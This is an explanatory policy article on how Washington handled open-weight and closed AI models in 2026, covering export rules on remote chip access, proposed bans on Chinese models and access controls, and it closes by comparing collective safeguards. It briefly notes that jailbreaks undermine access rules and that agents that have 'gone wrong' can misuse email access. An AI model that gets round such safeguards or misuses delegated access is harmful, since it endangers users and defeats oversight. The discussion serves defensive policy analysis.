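Chips are easier to control than files. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives such a company more than the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips (12 million on the government's performance scale). Running Kimi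 K3 takes about 48, so the rule is aimed at large-scale work such as training. It might make future open models lag further behind, but it doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### What Washington decided about open weights

By the start of December 2026, the US government had debated several restrictions on open models but had imposed none that applied generally. The release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the debate. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

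Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others published an open letter that month against what they called "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). They warned that limits could weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models. Both sides had money at stake, because cheap open models take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run them and Microsoft offers them through its cloud service.

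The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American open models more competitive. In August it also left open models out of its voluntary programme for testing powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls this a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. The exemption is odd as a safety measure, since testing before release is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. But a voluntary American programme would have had little influence over Moonshot.

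Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but the debate continued. That month Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

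The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China then published a joint investigation. The committees found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that no American open model matched them on price and performance. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists their main recommendations, which include banning the models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These proposals would leave most private companies and individuals free to use the models. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so different committee leaders will decide what to do with the proposals.

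Meanwhile, the US government took more control over closed models. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and it asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. If the report is right, the companies that were already holding features back face the strictest limits, while the government has placed the fewest on open models, which can't be withdrawn once released.

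### Joint delay, access rules and general defences

A developer that doesn't want to act alone can support three kinds of collective measure.

| Measure | Does it work against open copies? | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint delay | Only until open developers catch up, unless they join | One laboratory leaves, or the law forbids the agreement |
| Access rules for the strongest models | No, once a comparable model has open weights | False accounts, jailbreaks, useful defenders left out |
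| Defences that work against any agent | Yes | Slow repairs, organisations that can't afford protection |

Joint delay deals best with the danger of a race, because no participant falls behind the others by being careful. It works better for models than for software, since few companies can train a leading model. But it keeps useful features from everyone, including defenders.

Access rules avoid some of that loss because OpenAI and Anthropic can let a hospital or a browser maker use an advanced hacking model while refusing strangers. If open models remain six or seven months behind at hacking, the rules on any particular model will become much less effective after about that long. The developer can then restrict the next model, but it can't restore the protection the old rules gave. Government involvement could make the rules more consistent across companies, though it also lets officials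 favour some customers over others.

General defences don't depend on knowing who made an agent. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, neither GPT-6 Astra nor a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 can use that flaw against them. A bank that confirms unusual payments by telephone protects its customers from any agent that has gone wrong, and limits on automated accounts work similarly. In July, the White House set up a clearinghouse with companies to deal with software vulnerabilities. Nvidia's alliance for open security tools has grown to more than 230 members, though the member count doesn't measure how many systems are safer.

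These defences take time, which is the best reason to combine them with a delay or with early access for defenders. They also miss some mistakes. If an agent with full access to someone's email sends a private file to the wrong person, outside systems usually can't distinguish it from an ordinary message sent by the account's owner, so only the agent's own model or harness can stop it. When a feature mainly endangers the people who use it, a careful developer can therefore protect its own customers even while less careful copies are available.
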